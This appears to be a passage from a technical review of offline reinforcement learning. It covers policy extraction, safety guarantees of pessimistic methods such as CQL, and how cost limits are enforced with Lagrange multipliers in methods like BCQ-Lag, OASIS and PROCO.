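BCQ and CQL both aim to prevent errors in the critic. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) asked whether poor results come instead from policy extraction, the step that turns the critic's values into a policy. They chose methods that finish training the critic before training the policy, which excludes BCQ and CQL. This let them vary the data for each stage separately, in 15,488 training runs across eight environments.

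Their experiments compared three ways of extracting a policy:

- **Weighted cloning** copies recorded actions and favours those with higher values, as IQL does.
- **A constrained actor** follows the critic towards higher values while staying near the data, as TD3+BC does.
- **Sampling** draws candidates from a cloned policy and takes the one with the highest value, much as BCQ does.

The constrained actor matched or beat weighted cloning in 15 of 16 settings, and sampling usually came second. On a walking robot with varied, low-quality data, the choice of extraction method mattered far more than the choice of critic. With the same IQL critic, weighted cloning scored 99, sampling 140 and the constrained actor 191. With a critic that only estimates the behaviour policy's value, the constrained actor scored 193.

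In the large ant maze, by contrast, every extraction method scored 0 with the simpler critic and between 12 and 24 with IQL's critic, where sampling did best. The critic had to estimate the value of combining routes that no single recorded run had followed from end to end.

Park and colleagues also found that policies often do badly because they reach states unlike those in the data. When trained policies continued learning online, their performance improved along with their accuracy in the states they visited, while their accuracy in recorded states often did not change. Park and colleagues recommend collecting data that cover many states, even if the recorded actions are worse. BCQ and CQL mainly address unfamiliar actions in recorded states, rather than unfamiliar states.

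The best extraction method also depends on how researchers collect the data. *What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?* (2025) studied robots that repeatedly gather a batch of data and then retrain. For these robots, choosing among sampled actions clearly beat training a policy to maximise the critic's value, possibly because each new batch changes the mix of recorded actions. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* also separates proposing actions from choosing among them, so that one large cloned policy can serve many tasks, each with its own critic that needs less compute. As in BCQ, the critic cannot choose a good action that the cloned policy never proposes.

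## Does staying close to the data make a policy safe?

BCQ and CQL keep a policy near the recorded behaviour so that its value estimates stay reliable. Whether this also makes the policy safe depends on what the records contain and on what "safe" means. Some researchers call a policy safe if it earns at least as much reward as the behaviour policy. Others require it to stay within the data, or to keep its expected cost below a limit.

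A policy can be safe in one of these senses but not another. In the three-action example, the behaviour policy earns 5.6 at a cost of 1.6, which is below the cost limit of 3.

| Policy | Reward | Cost | At least as good as the behaviour policy | Inside the data | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 5 | 1 | no | yes | yes |
| Always B | 8 | 4 | yes | yes | no |
| B two-thirds of the time, otherwise A | 7 | 3 | yes | yes | yes |

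### No worse than the behaviour policy

Kumar and colleagues prove that CQL gives "safe policy improvement", which means that the new policy is unlikely to earn much less than the behaviour policy. Their Theorem 3.5 states that, with the two-sided penalty, the policy with the highest estimated value is the one that solves

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi,\hat M)-\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim d^{\pi}_{\hat M}}\big[D(s)\big].$$

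Here $\hat M$ is the decision problem whose transition probabilities are the frequencies in the data, and $d^{\pi}_{\hat M}$ describes how often $\pi$ visits each state in it. As before, $D(s)$ measures how far the policy departs from the recorded choices. The behaviour policy has $D=0$, so its penalty is zero. The solution $\pi^*$ must achieve at least as high a reward minus penalty, so its reward in $\hat M$ exceeds the behaviour policy's by at least its own penalty.

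Theorem 3.6 extends this to the real environment $M$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, $J(\pi^*,M)\ge J(\hat\pi_\beta,M)-\zeta$, where

$$\zeta=2K\,\mathbb E_{s\sim d^{\pi^*}_{\hat M}}\Big[\sqrt{\tfrac{|\mathcal A|\,(D(s)+1)}{n(s)}}\Big]-\big(J(\pi^*,\hat M)-J(\hat\pi_\beta,\hat M)\big),\qquad K=\frac{(1-\gamma)\,k_r+\gamma\,k_T R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The first term allows for sampling error. It grows with the number of actions $|\mathcal A|$ and shrinks as the number of records $n(s)$ of each state increases. The constants $k_r$ and $k_T$ depend on how random the rewards and transitions are, and on the chosen confidence level. The second term is the improvement measured in $\hat M$. If this improvement exceeds the first term, $\zeta$ is negative and the new policy is better than the old one. Otherwise the new policy may be worse by up to $\zeta$. At a discount factor of 0.99, $1/(1-\gamma)^2$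 is 10,000, so a useful guarantee can require a lot of data.

$J$ includes reward but not cost. Suppose the task in the example is a single decision in state $s$, and the policy chooses B with probability $p$. CQL then maximises $5+3p-6.25\,\alpha(p-0.2)^2$. At $\alpha=1$, the best $p$ is 0.44, for a reward of 6.32 and a cost of 2.32. At $\alpha=0.5$, $p$ is 0.68 and the cost is 3.04, just over the limit. At $\alpha=0.25$, the policy always chooses B, at a cost of 4. All three policies earn more reward than the behaviour policy, but whether they stay within the cost limit depends on the penalty weight $\alpha$, which isn't chosen to limit cost. More data allow a smaller $\alpha$, which here makes a violation more likely.

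Applying the theorem to cost instead of reward would not solve this, because it would compare the new policy's cost with the behaviour policy's, which may itself exceed the limit.

### Copying violations and filtering them out

In *OASIS* (2024), Yao, Cen and colleagues tested what happens when the behaviour policy exceeds the cost limit. They built "tempting" datasets, in which most recorded runs earn high rewards by breaking the limit and only a few are safe. In the six tasks, a simulated ball, car or drone must run or circle without crossing a safety boundary or otherwise incurring too much cost. Behavioural cloning exceeded the limit on all six, with costs 1.5 to 3.5 times the limit. BCQ-Lag, which adds a cost critic and an adjustable penalty on cost, also exceeded it on all six, with costs 2.0 to 5.2 times the limit. Yao and colleagues attribute BCQ-Lag's failure to the part of the method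 that pulls the policy towards the recorded behaviour.

An obvious remedy is to remove the bad examples. BC-Safe, a common baseline, clones only the recorded runs whose total cost is within the limit. But this also discards anything useful in the other runs. Suppose the limit is 3 and two recorded runs pass through the same junction:

| | Before the junction | After the junction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
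| Run 1 | reward 6, cost 1 | reward 2, cost 4 | reward 8, cost 5 |
| Run 2 | reward 1, cost 0 | reward 3, cost 1 | reward 4, cost 1 |

The filter drops run 1, so the best remaining behaviour earns 4. If the filter kept both runs, a policy could follow run 1 to the junction and run 2 from there, earning 9 at a cost of 2.

Filtering can also make a risky action look harmless. If an action has a cost of 50 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, its expected cost is 5, but the filter keeps only the runs where the cost was 0, so the action's average cost in the filtered data is 0.

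Deleting only the individual steps that incur a cost keeps more of the high-reward data, but it also keeps the states just before each violation, in which a crash may already be unavoidable. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, call such states "safe-yet-infeasible". They removed all unsafe data from 17 simulated robot tasks and counted a policy as safe if its total cost was at most 10. Policies that cloned the remaining data were unsafe on all 17 tasks, with an average cost 4.4 times that limit.

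### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Behaviour cloning imitates recorded actions one step at a time. A pessimistic method can avoid a recorded action that leads, several steps later, to a situation outside the data. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues found that this can produce good behaviour even when the rewards are wrong.

They replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the negatives of the true rewards. They then trained five methods, including CQL, IQL and two methods with proven pessimistic guarantees, ATAC and PSPI. The experiments took about 16,000 runs. The table gives some of the D4RL scores, averaged over ten runs. In the last column, the rewards are correct but the data lack the transitions in which the robot falls.

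| Dataset (behaviour policy's score) | Method | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated | True reward, no falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium (44.3) | ATAC | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 | 88.1 |
| | CQL | 85.0 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 | 46.3 |
| Walker2d, medium (62.0) | ATAC | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 | 86.4 |
| | CQL | 81.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert (64.4) | ATAC | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 | – |
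| | CQL | 75.2 | 81.2 | 69.6 | 42.4 | – |

On the Hopper data, ATAC scored higher with each of the wrong rewards than with the true one. Its policies also stayed upright for almost all of the 1,000 steps in an episode, compared with 457 for the behaviour policy.

This is partly due to the data. Hopper's episodes end when it falls, so longer recorded runs tend to earn more. Li and colleagues also deleted the falls whenever they used wrong rewards, because otherwise a policy could stay inside the data by falling. After the deletion, falling takes a policy outside the data, and a pessimistic method gives that a very low value. The policy therefore keeps hopping, even when the rewards penalise hopping. HalfCheetah has no such bias, because all its episodes last 1,000 steps however badly it runs, and ATAC's score on it fell by about half when the rewards were wrong.

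CQL collapsed on the Walker2d data, but the wrong rewards were probably not the main cause, because it scored only 2.1 even with the true rewards and no falls. Li and colleagues suggest that training became less stable without records that mark the end of an episode.

Varied data weakened the effect. On the training history of a Hopper policy, which contains many ways of staying upright, ATAC scored 101.5 with the true rewards and between 48 and 77 with the wrong ones. More diverse data can therefore make a method more dependent on correct rewards.

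Li and colleagues also tested 15 tasks in which a robot arm has to reach a goal, such as inserting a peg. Each dataset contained 10 runs of a scripted policy and 100 noisy versions of it. Successful runs ended at the goal, while failed runs continued until time ran out. On the peg task, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true rewards and 83% to 92% with the wrong ones, compared with 58% for cloning.

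### Why pessimism acts like a constraint

Li and colleagues' theory treats leaving the data as a cost. Let $c_\mu(s,a)$ be 1 if the data distribution $\mu$ never produces the pair $(s,a)$, and 0 otherwise. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic method approximately solves

$$\max_\pi\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\tilde r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_\mu(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le0,$$

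where $\tilde r$ is the reward in the data, right or wrong. This is a CMDP with a cost limit of zero, although nobody gave the method a cost function. They call the resulting tendency to stay inside the data a "survival instinct".

The proof covers every reward function that agrees with $\tilde r$ on the data, however low it is elsewhere. A pessimistic method must do nearly as well as any well-covered policy under all of these functions. One of them is $\tilde r-\lambda c_\mu$, the recorded reward minus a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, for leaving the data. The method therefore behaves as if that penalty applied.

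Good performance requires a further condition, which Li and colleagues call positive data bias. Every policy that nearly solves the constrained problem with $\tilde r$ must come within about $\epsilon$ of the best possible true reward. If the data also cover everything the best policy does, the learned policy falls short of the best by at most $\epsilon$ plus an error that shrinks with more data and more pessimism.

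The proofs cover ATAC, PSPI and several other methods, including those of Liu, Agarwal and colleagues that count how often each state-action pair occurs, but they do not cover BCQ or CQL.

Bias in the data can also work against the designer. If the data favour some groups of people over others, relabelling the records with a fairer reward may not correct the policy. Li and colleagues describe this as a risk of the same effect.

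### A test with real costs

The theory implies that if the data contain only safe states, and some safe policy can stay among them, a pessimistic method will rarely leave them. It should therefore avoid safe-yet-infeasible states, because they inevitably lead to unsafe states, which are outside the data.

Li and colleagues tested whether staying close to the data makes a policy safe, using 16 datasets from the offline safety benchmark by Liu and colleagues. They deleted every transition with a cost and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest, without giving either method a cost limit. Judged by a cost limit of about 34, ATAC's policies met it on nine datasets and PSPI's on six. The best specialised method for each dataset, trained on all the data and given the limit, met it on seven.

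This is a good result for such a simple filter, but it falls well short of the theory, in which a policy that stays inside the filtered data incurs no cost. ATAC's lowest average cost on any dataset was about 17, and on the four tasks that involve moving in a circle, its cost was 2.8 to 6 times the limit. ATAC and PSPI would have failed on all 16 datasets under the stricter limit of 10 that Xue and colleagues used. Li and colleagues also picked the settings by testing trained policies in the simulator, and they describe the results as preliminary.

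### Generating safer data

Yao and colleagues change the dataset before training. They first tried giving more weight to records with high reward and low cost. This worked when the dataset covered every kind of behaviour, but not on tempting data, which contained too few of those records.

Their method, OASIS, instead generates new records with a diffusion model, trained on short pieces of recorded runs together with the reward and cost of each piece. It works as follows:

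1. Pick a recorded state, a target reward and a target cost within the limit.
2. Generate a sequence of states from that starting point to match the targets.
3. Use a second model to infer which action leads from each state to the next.
4. Estimate the reward and cost of each step with two further models.
5. Train BCQ-Lag on the generated data.

The table compares this with BCQ-Lag trained on the original tempting data. Costs are divided by the limit, so a value above 1 is a violation.

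| Task | BCQ-Lag reward | BCQ-Lag cost | OASIS reward | OASIS cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, run | 0.51 | 1.96 | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| Car, run | 0.96 | 2.31 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Drone, run | 0.76 | 5.19 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| Ball, circle | 0.76 | 2.62 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Car, circle | 0.79 | 3.25 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Drone, circle | 0.88 | 3.90 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

OASIS met the limit on average in every task, and it lost little reward on the ball and car circle tasks. For the running drone and the circling car, though, results varied so much across the three training runs that at least one run must have exceeded the limit. FISOR, Zheng and colleagues' method for limiting the worst single violation, met the limit on five of the six tasks without new data, but it earned less reward than OASIS on four of those five.

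Yao and colleagues also bound how far the final policy's cost can exceed the limit. The bound is the combined error of the generator, the action model and the final training, multiplied by $2C_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $C_{\max}$ is the largest cost of one step. If that cost is 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, a combined error of 0.1 allows an excess of 20. They acknowledge that zero violations remain hard to achieve when the recorded behaviour is poor.

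### Generating the missing violations

Some datasets have the opposite problem and contain no safety violations. If a human operator always stops a robot before it hits anything, the records contain no collisions, so a cost critic cannot learn from them which states are dangerous. Xue and colleagues' method, PROCO, generates the missing violations.

PROCO starts from a written description of the safety rule, which a large language model turns into a cost function. PROCO instructs the model to write a cautious version that also marks states close to a violation as unsafe. It then checks this function against the safe data and up to 100 real violations, if any are available. If the function misses a violation or marks too much or too little of the safe data as unsafe, the language model revises it.

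PROCO also trains several models of how the robot moves. Starting from recorded states, it simulates a few steps ahead, with some noise added to the policy's actions, and keeps the simulated runs that end up breaking the rule. From these it estimates the worst violation that will follow each action, even if the policy does its best to avoid one:

$$Q_h(s,a)=(1-\gamma)h(s)+\gamma\max\Big\{h(s),\;\max_{s'}\min_{a'}Q_h(s',a')\Big\}.$$

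$h(s)$ is positive when state $s$ breaks the rule. The inner maximum takes the worst next state $s'$ that any movement model predicts, so a positive $Q_h$ can mark a recorded state as dangerous before the rule is broken. An existing method then uses these estimates instead of its own.

Without PROCO, FISOR exceeded the cost limit on all 17 tasks that had no unsafe training data. Its average cost was 10.7 times the limit, worse than plain cloning's, because it estimated that every recorded state was safe and so was free to pursue reward. With PROCO added, FISOR met the limit on 15 of the tasks. PROCO also raised the number of tasks within the limit from 1 to 12 for the method CAPS and from 2 to 8 for the method LSPC. Average reward fell by at least half for all three methods, with FISOR's falling from 0.50 to 0.14.

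Part of that loss is unavoidable, since the original policies earned their rewards by breaking the rule. But PROCO also reduced reward when Xue and colleagues restored all the recorded violations, so some of the loss comes from its caution. Longer simulations made navigation less safe, apparently because errors in the movement models built up. Using DeepSeek R1 as the language model produced less safe policies than using OpenAI's o4-mini or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

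### Adding a shield to safe policy improvement

A shield is a filter that lets a policy choose only actions that meet a safety test. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) combines a shield with SPIBB, an older method for safe policy improvement. Where a state-action pair has too few records, SPIBB keeps the behaviour policy's probability for that action. It assigns the remaining probability in each state to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value. This protects reward, but SPIBB may keep dangerous actions that the behaviour policy takes.

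The shield needs to know which states are unsafe, which states are the goal, and which transitions are possible. It does not need the transition probabilities, which it estimates from the data in three steps:

1. For each transition, compute the range that is likely to contain its true probability. With $N$ records of a state-action pair, the range extends $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta_T)/(2N)}$ to either side of the estimate, where $\delta_T$ is the permitted chance of error for one transition.
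2. For each action, find the probability of reaching the goal without entering an unsafe state, assuming the worst probabilities within those ranges and the safest choices afterwards.
3. Allow the action only if this probability exceeds $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is the largest acceptable risk.

SPIBB then improves the policy using only the allowed actions. The shield also filters the behaviour policy, so falling back on it cannot reintroduce a forbidden action.

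The ranges can be wide. One of the test problems has 50 states, four actions and four possible outcomes per action, or 800 transitions in all. With 100 records of an action, the margin must be 0.22 on each side for a 90% chance that every range is correct. Reducing the margin to 0.022 takes 10,000 records.

With the same 90% probability, every action the shield allows actually leaves a way to reach the goal with a risk of at most $\theta$. This does not limit the policy's total risk, because the shield does not count risks already taken. Suppose one action has a 10% chance of disaster and otherwise leaves the state unchanged, while another leads safely to the goal. At $\theta=0.2$, the shield allows the risky action every time. A policy that takes it ten times before heading for the goal has a 65% chance of disaster.

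Galesloot and colleagues tested the method 1,000 times at each dataset size on four problems, from a 26-state river with a waterfall to a simplified Pac-Man game with about 118,000 states. With little data, the shield improved both the average reward and the average of the worst ten runs. At every dataset size in the Pac-Man game, the worst ten runs with the shield did better than the average run without it. With plenty of data, the method performed about the same with or without the shield.

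The experiments measured safety only indirectly, through the negative reward for entering an unsafe state. A negative average shows that a policy sometimes enters one, but a policy with a positive average may do so too. On a frozen lake with holes in the ice, shielded policies learned from small datasets avoided the holes but did not reach the goal. In some states of the test problems, no action met the threshold. The program then allowed the safest action and any others with nearly the same risk, so the guarantee did not apply in those states.

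## How is a cost limit enforced with a Lagrange multiplier?

A policy that stays close to the data can still exceed a cost limit, so most offline methods enforce the limit separately. They usually do this with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight on cost that rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls otherwise.

### From a limit to a price

Let $J_r(\pi)$ and $J_c(\pi)$ be the expected total reward and cost of a policy. The constrained problem asks for the highest $J_r$ with $J_c\le d$. The Lagrangian combines the two:

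$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big),\qquad\lambda\ge0.$$

Each policy can be judged by the smallest value of $L$ over all $\lambda \ge 0$. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and raising $\lambda$ lowers $L$ without bound. If the policy keeps within the limit, the smallest value is $J_r$, reached at $\lambda=0$. The policy that maximises this smallest value is therefore the best policy within the limit.

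Programs usually swap the order and look for the multiplier that minimises $\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda)$. For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is a constant, so maximising $L$ is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r-\lambda c$. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) cites a proof that both orders give the same value in a CMDP, a property called a zero duality gap. Training then alternates between two steps:

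1. Improve the policy for the reward $r-\lambda c$.
2. Update the multiplier: $\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big)$.

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how fast the multiplier $\lambda$ adjusts. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) uses the same alternating updates and also caps $\lambda$, because its best value lies in a bounded range.

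### Two actions and one price

In the three-action example, suppose the policy can choose only A (reward 5, cost 1) or B (reward 8, cost 4), and the cost limit is 3. If it chooses B with probability $p$, its reward is $5+3p$ and its cost is $1+3p$. The limit allows $p$ up to two-thirds, which gives the best mixture from before, with a reward of 7 at a cost of 3. The Lagrangian is

$$L=5+3p-\lambda(3p-2)=5+2\lambda+3p\,(1-\lambda).$$

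When $\lambda<1$, always choosing B maximizes $L$, giving $8-\lambda$. When $\lambda>1$, always choosing A maximizes $L$, giving $5+2\lambda$. This maximum is lowest at $\lambda=1$, where it equals 7, the best reward within the limit. If the policy had to choose the same action every time, the best reward within the limit would be A's 5, leaving a gap of 2 between it and 7.

At $\lambda=1$ the actions tie, since $5-1=8-4$, and every mixture of them scores the same, so the correct multiplier doesn't determine how often to choose each action. A greedy policy switches between them. With $\eta=0.1$ and ties going to B, the policy chooses B at a multiplier of 0.9, which raises the multiplier to 1.0. It chooses B again, which raises the multiplier to 1.1, and then chooses A, which lowers it back to 0.9. The cycle B, B, A averages a reward of 7 and a cost of 3, but the final policy when training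 stops is either A or B, and B exceeds the limit.

### When the cost estimate is wrong

In online training, a program can run the policy and measure its cost. Liu and colleagues did this when they trained policies to collect data for their benchmark, updating the multiplier from new runs even where the base method learned from old experience. In offline training, the multiplier update has to use the cost critic's estimate.

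Suppose the critic estimates B's cost at 2.4 when its true cost is 4. A policy that always chooses B then appears to be 0.6 below the limit, so the multiplier falls to zero and the policy settles on B, even though its true cost is a third over the limit. Training looks stable because the multiplier has stopped changing.

A smaller error does less damage. If the critic outputs 3.5 for B, the policy appears to meet the limit at $p=0.8$, where the true cost is 3.4. If it outputs 5, the policy stops at $p=0.5$ and gives up half a point of reward. If the estimate for A also exceeds 3, no policy appears to meet the limit, and the multiplier keeps rising. Q-learning methods in Liu and colleagues' benchmark alternated between unsafe and overly cautious behavior, which they attribute to both underestimates and overestimates of cost.

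Even an accurate critic can lead to a wrong multiplier if the limit applies to undiscounted cost. *C2IQL* (Liu, Li and Zhang) identifies discounted cost values as a source of inaccuracy. For example, if the limit is 40 over 1,000 steps, the discount factor is 0.99 and cost accrues evenly, a total of 40 has a discounted value of about 4 at the start, so the program should compare the critic's output with 4. But a policy that incurs a cost of 1 in each of the last 400 steps would pass this test, because its discounted cost at the start is only about 0.24, even though its total of 400 is ten times the limit.

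### Learning as a game

Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, brought the multiplier to fixed datasets before BCQ-Lag existed. They treat the problem as a repeated game. One player chooses a policy, the other chooses a multiplier for each limit, and the answer is the average over all rounds. They minimise a main cost, but in terms of reward each round works as follows:

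1. Find the best policy for the current multipliers by fitted Q-iteration. This fits a Q-function to the targets $r-\lambda c+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$ over the whole dataset, recomputes the targets and repeats.
2. Estimate the policy's reward and cost separately by fitted Q-evaluation, which uses the policy's own next action in place of the maximum.
3. Average all the policies so far, and all the multipliers.
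4. Compare the average policy's Lagrangian under the least favourable multipliers with the best policy's Lagrangian under the average multipliers. Stop if the two are close enough.
5. Otherwise raise the price of each cost that exceeded its limit and lower the others, keeping the sum of the multipliers below a cap.

The program uses the average policy by drawing one stored policy at random at the start of a run and following it to the end. In the example, averaging the cycle B, B, A gives exactly the best mixture. The average multiplier is 1, both Lagrangian values are 7, and the game ends.

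Le and colleagues first tested this method on a frozen lake, an 8-by-8 grid with holes, using data from 5,000 runs of a deliberately imperfect policy. They limited the chance of falling into a hole to 10%, about three-quarters of that policy's rate. The learned policy met the limit and reached the goal about as often as an online DQN trained without the limit.

A harder test used a simulated racing car, with camera images as the state, 12 possible actions and a dataset of about 94,000 recorded transitions. Braking and distance from the centre of the lane were each limited to 75% of their level under an online policy trained only for speed. Braking exceeded its limit in the first few rounds, but the final mixture met both limits and drove almost as well as the online policy. An older method, trained once with the multipliers from the game, did not keep to the limits acceptably.

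The guarantee requires broad data because it depends on a concentration coefficient, which measures how much more common a state-action pair could become under any sequence of policies than it is in the data. Le and colleagues show that the coefficient is at most $LM$ if no state can become more than $L$ times as common as it is in the data and the policy that collected the data chooses every action with probability above $1/M$ in every state. In the three-action example, C never occurs, so no finite $M$ meets the second condition. The error bound grows with the square root of the coefficient. At a discount factor of 0.99, the bound for cost also multiplies the estimation error by about 1,000.

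Fitted Q-iteration has no other protection against C, because it takes the maximum over every action. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) adapted the method to continuous actions in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, and it diverged on all three simulated robots they tried. They attribute the divergence to errors in the values of out-of-distribution actions.

Later work uses the same game with different components. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, combine an offline learning method with an online optimiser. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) proves its result for a policy drawn at random from all rounds, but its experiments use the last policy, which performed well.

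### Damping the swings

Storing hundreds of policies is awkward, so most deep-learning methods keep only the current one and try to stop the swings. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explain the swings with control theory in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. The usual multiplier update adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. The multiplier keeps rising while cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as cost returns to the limit and then pushes cost too far down.

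The example shows this clearly if the policy changes gradually. Let $p$ rise at a rate equal to the slope of the Lagrangian, $3(1-\lambda)$, and let $\lambda$ rise at the rate $\alpha(3p-2)$, where $\alpha$ is a learning rate. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

$$\ddot p=-9\alpha\,\big(p-\tfrac23\big).$$

This is the equation of a frictionless spring, which swings around two-thirds forever. Stooke and colleagues add a term to the multiplier that is proportional to the current violation. With strength $\beta$, the equation becomes

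$$\ddot p=-9\beta\,\dot p-9\alpha\,\big(p-\tfrac23\big),$$

and the new term acts as friction, so $p$ settles at two-thirds. Their full rule also reacts to a rise in cost before it reaches the limit:

$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,I+K_D\,\partial\big).$$

Here $\Delta=J_c-d$ is the current violation, $I$ is the running total of violations (never below zero), and $\partial$ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if cost fell. The gains $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ weight the proportional, integral and derivative terms, hence the name PID.

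Stooke and colleagues tested the rule online in Safety Gym, where simulated robots must reach goals while avoiding hazards. The plain multiplier oscillated or overshot in most environments. Adding the proportional term removed most of the oscillation and kept rewards high. Updating the plain multiplier faster also stopped the oscillation, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward.

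They made two other changes that carry over to offline methods. They trained separate critics for reward and cost, because a single critic trained on $r-\lambda c$ would be out of date whenever $\lambda$ changed. They also divided the actor's objective by $1+\lambda$, so that a large $\lambda$ wouldn't cause huge policy updates. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) similarly takes a weighted average of reward and cost to keep the combined value within bounds.

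Suitable gains depend on the scale of the rewards. If all rewards in the example were ten times larger, A and B would tie at $\lambda=10$ instead of 1, and $\lambda$ would take longer to reach that value with the same gains.

PID control doesn't correct a biased cost critic. When the critic outputs 2.4 for B, the multiplier still falls to zero.

### Building BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag

Xu and colleagues used BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag as baselines for their own method, CPQ, which marks out-of-distribution actions as too costly. BCQ-Lag includes cost wherever BCQ ranks actions. One way to write a training step is:

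1. Update the VAE and generate ten candidate actions for each next state $s'$, as in BCQ.
2. Choose the candidate $a'$ with the highest $Q_r(s',a')-\lambda Q_c(s',a')$.
3. Move the reward critics towards $r+\gamma Q_r(s',a')$ and the cost critic towards $c+\gamma Q_c(s',a')$.
4. Adjust the perturbation network to raise $Q_r-\lambda Q_c$.
5. Average $Q_c$ over the policy's actions at recorded states, compare the result with the limit and update $\lambda$.

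Both targets in step 3 must use the same action. If the program took the highest reward and the lowest cost among the candidates separately, it would credit the policy with B's reward of 8 at A's cost of 1. Step 2 is also needed because, if cost affected only the perturbation network, the multiplier could only adjust each candidate slightly, and the policy would still pick the one with the highest reward.

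Step 5 states the constraint as Xu and colleagues do, which can underestimate a run's cost. The limit applies to a whole run, but many recorded states come from the middle of one, where less cost remains. If cost is undiscounted and spread evenly over a run, the average remaining cost is about half the total, so a policy whose cost is twice the limit would appear to meet it exactly. Le and colleagues avoid this by estimating cost from the starting states.

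BEAR-Lag has an ordinary actor, which BEAR already keeps near the data with a multiplier of its own. Writing that multiplier as $\nu$, the actor maximises

$$\mathbb E\big[Q_r(s,a)-\lambda Q_c(s,a)\big]-\nu\,\big(\mathrm{MMD}(\pi,\pi_\beta)-0.05\big).$$

Xu and colleagues describe BCQ-Lag's penalties only as adaptive. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and the benchmark by Liu and colleagues use PID multipliers for both methods. The benchmark sets the gains to 0.1, 0.003 and 0.001 for every task. If the policy in the example stayed at B, the multiplier would take about 300 updates to rise from zero to 1 with these gains, a small fraction of the 100,000 or more training steps.

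Both methods remain common baselines. *CORMA* (2026), which deals with several limits at once, gives each limit its own multiplier.

### Adding a cost multiplier to CQL

Liu and colleagues note that the same addition works for other offline methods based on Q-learning. In CQL, the reward critic keeps its penalty, a second critic learns cost, and the actor maximises

$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q_r(s,a)-\lambda Q_c(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

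The last term, which CQL inherits from SAC, helps reduce the swings by rewarding varied choices. With the true values for A and B, this term makes a mixture of the two actions better than either alone, and the policy can settle at the correct two-to-one ratio when $\lambda\approx0.77$.

CQL's penalty changes the multiplier needed to meet the limit. At a penalty weight of 1, CQL's estimates settled near 5.5 for A and 5.95 for B. If we ignore the $\log\pi$ term, the two actions then tie at $\lambda=0.45/3=0.15$ instead of 1, although the correct mixture is the same. Above a weight of 1.6, CQL's estimate for A exceeds its estimate for B, so the policy earns less reward than the limit would allow, even with a multiplier of zero.

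The cost critic also needs protection, because CQL lowers the reward estimate of the untried action C but leaves its false cost of 0 unchanged. The multiplier is a single number for the whole task, so high costs in other states might raise it to 3. A's score would then be $5.5-3=2.5$, while C would have no penalty. C would score higher than A unless CQL had lowered C's reward estimate to 2.5 or less.

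One remedy is to reverse the sign of the penalty for the cost critic. *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds CQL's two-sided penalty to the reward critic's objective and subtracts it from the cost critic's, which raises the estimated cost of the policy's actions. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) raises cost estimates only for unsafe and out-of-distribution actions.

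The name "CQL-Lagrange" can mislead here. Kumar and colleagues use it for the version of CQL that tunes its penalty weight automatically, which has no cost limit. These methods can contain three different multipliers:

| Multiplier | Rises when | What a higher value does |
|---|---|---|
| Cost multiplier $\lambda$ | estimated cost exceeds the cost limit | moves the actor away from costly actions |
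| CQL's penalty weight $\alpha$ | the soft maximum exceeds recorded actions' values by more than a threshold | makes the reward critic more pessimistic |
| BEAR's divergence multiplier $\nu$ | the policy's actions are too far from recorded ones | pulls the actor towards the data |

SAC can use a fourth Lagrange multiplier to control how varied the policy's choices are, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The weight of 0.75 in BCQ's target is also written $\lambda$, but it is a fixed setting, not a Lagrange multiplier.

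### Can the cost limit conflict with staying near the data?

Xu and colleagues argue that the two usual limits, one on cost and one on divergence from the behaviour policy, can conflict. *Learning Conservative Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data* (2025) still uses both. If the data mix safe and unsafe behaviour, a policy that matches them will reproduce some of the unsafe actions and may exceed the cost limit. Removing the unsafe records lets the policy meet both limits but, as with BC-Safe, loses the high rewards in those records.

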